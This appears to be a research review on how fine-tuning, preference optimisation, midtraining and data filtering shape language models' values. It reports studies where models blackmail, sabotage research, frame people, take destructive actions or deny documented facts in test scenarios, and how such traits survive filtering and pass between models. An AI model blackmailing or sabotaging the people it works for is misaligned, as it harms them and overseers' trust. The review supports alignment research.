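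Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) provide an academic check in *Value Drifts*, using open models and public data. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and, at intervals during training, asked them 550 questions on 11 contested topics. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the smallest Llama model's probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38. Most of this change came in the first 9% of training. Training on the Alpaca instructions barely changed neutrality but raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15. Each shift was toward the most common stance in the dataset, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Neither collection was meant to teach values.

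Bhatia and colleagues then used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. They reported little or no change in values with two standard datasets, but their figures show support rising on climate change, by 0.20 with the PPO algorithm and by 0.27 with SimPO. Both changes are larger than Alpaca's effect on immigration.

Preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mostly in style, so they contain little information about values. When the researchers wrote 9,453 pairs of answers with opposite stances, the DPO algorithm changed the model's values substantially. PPO, which penalises KL divergence from the fine-tuned model, still changed support for immigration by at most 0.02. How much training changes a model's values therefore depends on the contrast between paired answers and the strength of the penalty, as well as the order of the stages.

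Olmo 3 allows a similar test on a complete pipeline with public data. *Where do LLM values come from* uses 43,960 questions to trace 265 values through the model's training. Values changed most during instruction fine-tuning and DPO, and very little during reinforcement learning, which used only tasks with checkable answers. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) reports that safety-related values rose during fine-tuning and fell again during DPO. This limits the claim that fine-tuning settles a model's values, although Conmy and Engels also co-wrote the Gemini report.

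### Good actions and good reasons

Anthropic's tests put a model in charge of a task and give it an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these scenarios. They generated similar scenarios and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which Claude did not misbehave. The rate fell only to 15%.

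One reason may be that the data was so close to what the model already tended to write. If 78% of the model's answers were already acceptable, keeping only those would shift the distribution by ln(1/0.78), or about 0.25 nats.

The researchers then gave Claude instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning when it wrote the answers, and removed the instructions before training. The best version lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%. A different dataset, in which users faced the ethical dilemma and the model advised them, did as well with only 3 million tokens. At the length of the earlier transcripts, that would be about 1,000 conversations.

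The way the answers were written greatly affected the misbehaviour rate. In the last step, Claude compared each answer with its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, and then rewrote the answer. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone. Their comparison has no control for the effect of adding unrelated text, unlike the boxed-answer experiment. They repeated some measurements with equal numbers of transcripts and got similar results, but the answers with reasoning may also have been longer or more carefully written.

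The honeypot scores predicted behaviour elsewhere poorly. Training directly on honeypot scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated assessment, while the advice-trained model had the best overall score on an older version of that assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models that Anthropic trained on the synthetic scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

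### Documents before reinforcement learning

Anthropic also trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution, including blog posts, podcast transcripts and fiction, before fine-tuning them on ordinary conversations. The approach resembles Model Spec Midtraining (Li, Wichers et al., 2026). Training on a corpus of more than 300 million tokens reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, and a mixture that emphasised stories reduced it from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, so this effect did not come from a small dataset.

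To test whether the improvement lasts, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller model, three of them trained on the constitution documents, and gave all four reinforcement learning. The three versions trained on the documents kept their advantage. However, the reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness and so pushed in the same direction as the documents, which made this an easier test than training on unrelated tasks would have been.

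OpenAI ran a harder test in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), using a dataset from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice and colleagues, 2026). Tice and colleagues had found that documents about well-behaved AI improved behaviour even after fine-tuning and DPO, and that adding them in the last 10% of base-model training captured most of the benefit. OpenAI made three versions of a pretrained model the size of its o4-mini. It trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing the aligned action and another on the same number about AIs choosing the misaligned action, with about 340 million tokens in each set. The third version skipped this stage. All three then had fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

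| Test after reinforcement learning | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions like the documents | Aligned documents best, misaligned documents worst |
| Conversations | Both kinds of document equal to or better than none, with little consistent difference between them |
| Tasks as an agent | No significant difference on average |

On one conversational benchmark, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs did better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document make alignment more salient, which might help the model learn good behaviour later. Each condition was run only once, so some of these differences may be noise.

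Blackmail was an exception, because in OpenAI's version of that scenario the model trained on aligned documents behaved better than the one trained on misaligned documents. The two companies' results therefore conflict less than their conclusions do. Anthropic's documents explained the character it wanted in many formats, while OpenAI's described AIs making particular choices. The models and the later training also differed, so no one can tell which difference mattered.

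Reinforcement learning can also produce a broad shift by itself. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI models in realistic scenarios, rewarding beneficial traits. Scores improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some in fields outside the training data. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models*, harmful fine-tuning also eroded the trained traits less. The small role of the later stages in Gemini may therefore reflect what Google rewarded rather than a limit of reinforcement learning.

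### Deleting examples and replacing them

Deleting the fine-tuning examples that show a behaviour often fails to remove that behaviour from the model. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, also from June 2026, examines three behaviours of Gemini 3 Flash: expressing distress when a user keeps saying it is wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and blackmailing in a contrived scenario.

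The team took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on different models' answers to them. Training on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers produced blackmail and date confusion in the trained model. Training on the answers in Olmo's own dataset, which came from other models, did not.

The researchers then changed the answers to only a small group of prompts. For blackmail, these were the 540 prompts that involved role-play, and for date confusion, the 734 where an answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for that group alone produced the behaviour, and using Olmo's for that group alone removed it. But deleting the group from the Gemini data had almost no effect.

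Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, largely reproduced this with open models. He fine-tuned Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super on 20,000 answers from Gemma 4, which blackmails nearly every time in the test scenario:

| Training data | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| The same, with 844 role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| The same, with those prompts answered by a Qwen model | 8.7% |

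The trait did not transfer to a smaller Qwen base model, so the effect depends on the student.

Censorship was even harder to filter out. Conmy trained a small Llama model on answers from Qwen3.5-9B, which often denies documented facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen massacre. A filter found only 4 China-related examples among the 20,000. With those removed, the Llama model still denied about 35% of the facts after training, compared with about 1% before. Adding 660 prompts about China with honest answers lowered the rate to about 5%.

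### Why the behaviour survives deletion

The simplest explanation for why a trait survives filtering is that filters miss mild examples. Conmy tested this for distress by combining several passes of a filter, which removed 1,988 answers instead of 1,011. The student's average distress score fell only from 0.68 to 0.63 on a ten-point scale, a change within the variation between runs. This is evidence against the filter simply being careless, but the remaining answers could still contain traces of distress too faint for any judge to detect.

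Subliminal learning is a less likely cause, at least in its original form, which requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different models, and the models in each of Conmy's pairs came from different companies. A related effect might still contribute, since *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) cites experiments in which a teacher's sentiments passed between model families even after researchers had paraphrased the whole dataset.

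Changing the teacher removed blackmail and date confusion, which rules out the possibility that pretraining determines those two habits whatever the fine-tuning data contain. Distress, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed and depended little on which teacher answered them. Google DeepMind could not tell whether Gemini's usual prompts leave the right response unspecified or include answers that teach frustration.

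The persona account fits more of the results. Even without the role-play examples, thousands of other answers may suggest the kind of assistant that would blackmail. In Google DeepMind's mixtures, date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers, as it might if each answer added a little evidence. But the three habits responded differently, so a single "Gemini" persona can't explain them all. When Conmy removed every answer that mentioned Gemma or Google, his student model stopped identifying itself as Gemma but remained just as distressed, so it was not simply imitating what it knew about Gemma.

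Deletion also leaves the model to extrapolate its role-play behaviour from the remaining examples, whereas a replacement answer directly trains it to behave differently in role-play. Under several of these accounts, this would explain why replacement works better, but it doesn't show where the extrapolated behaviour comes from.

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee, supervised by two of the Gemini researchers, tested filtering on seven behaviours in Olmo 3. From 25,000 examples, they removed the 10% or 25% that various methods rated most responsible for a behaviour, then trained the model again. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples included a response telling users that their feelings were valid, but the model still did this after they removed the top 10%.

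Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of the behaviours, so the examples probably elicited an assistant character that the model had already learned in midtraining. Refusal was the exception. It did not appear after training on code, and filtering reduced it.

The same methods worked when the source of a behaviour was distinct. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, and a model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing 6,000 examples selected by a model judge eliminated 97% of the risky ones and reduced the rate to zero. Removing half the data at random reduced it to 13.9%.

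Filtering can also reduce a model's knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical tokens from pretraining data. For their largest models, this reduced medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have. A model can't infer medical facts from indirect evidence about its character, as it can with habits.

Repeated training runs are needed to tell whether a small change in a model's behavior after data filtering comes from the filtering or from chance. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), one student model's rate of destructive actions was 8.8% when trained on all 1,200 examples and 27.8% when trained with one example removed. The paper attributes this difference to random variation between runs.

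### A habit that returned through recycled answers

Production models can pass habits to their successors in the same way. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the frequent use of goblin metaphors to training for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. The reward for nerdy style had favoured answers with goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

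During training, mentions of goblins and other creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI also found many answers with these mentions in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which suggests a loop in which answers rewarded in one model become training examples for the next. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out the creature words, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding assistant to suppress mentions of goblins.
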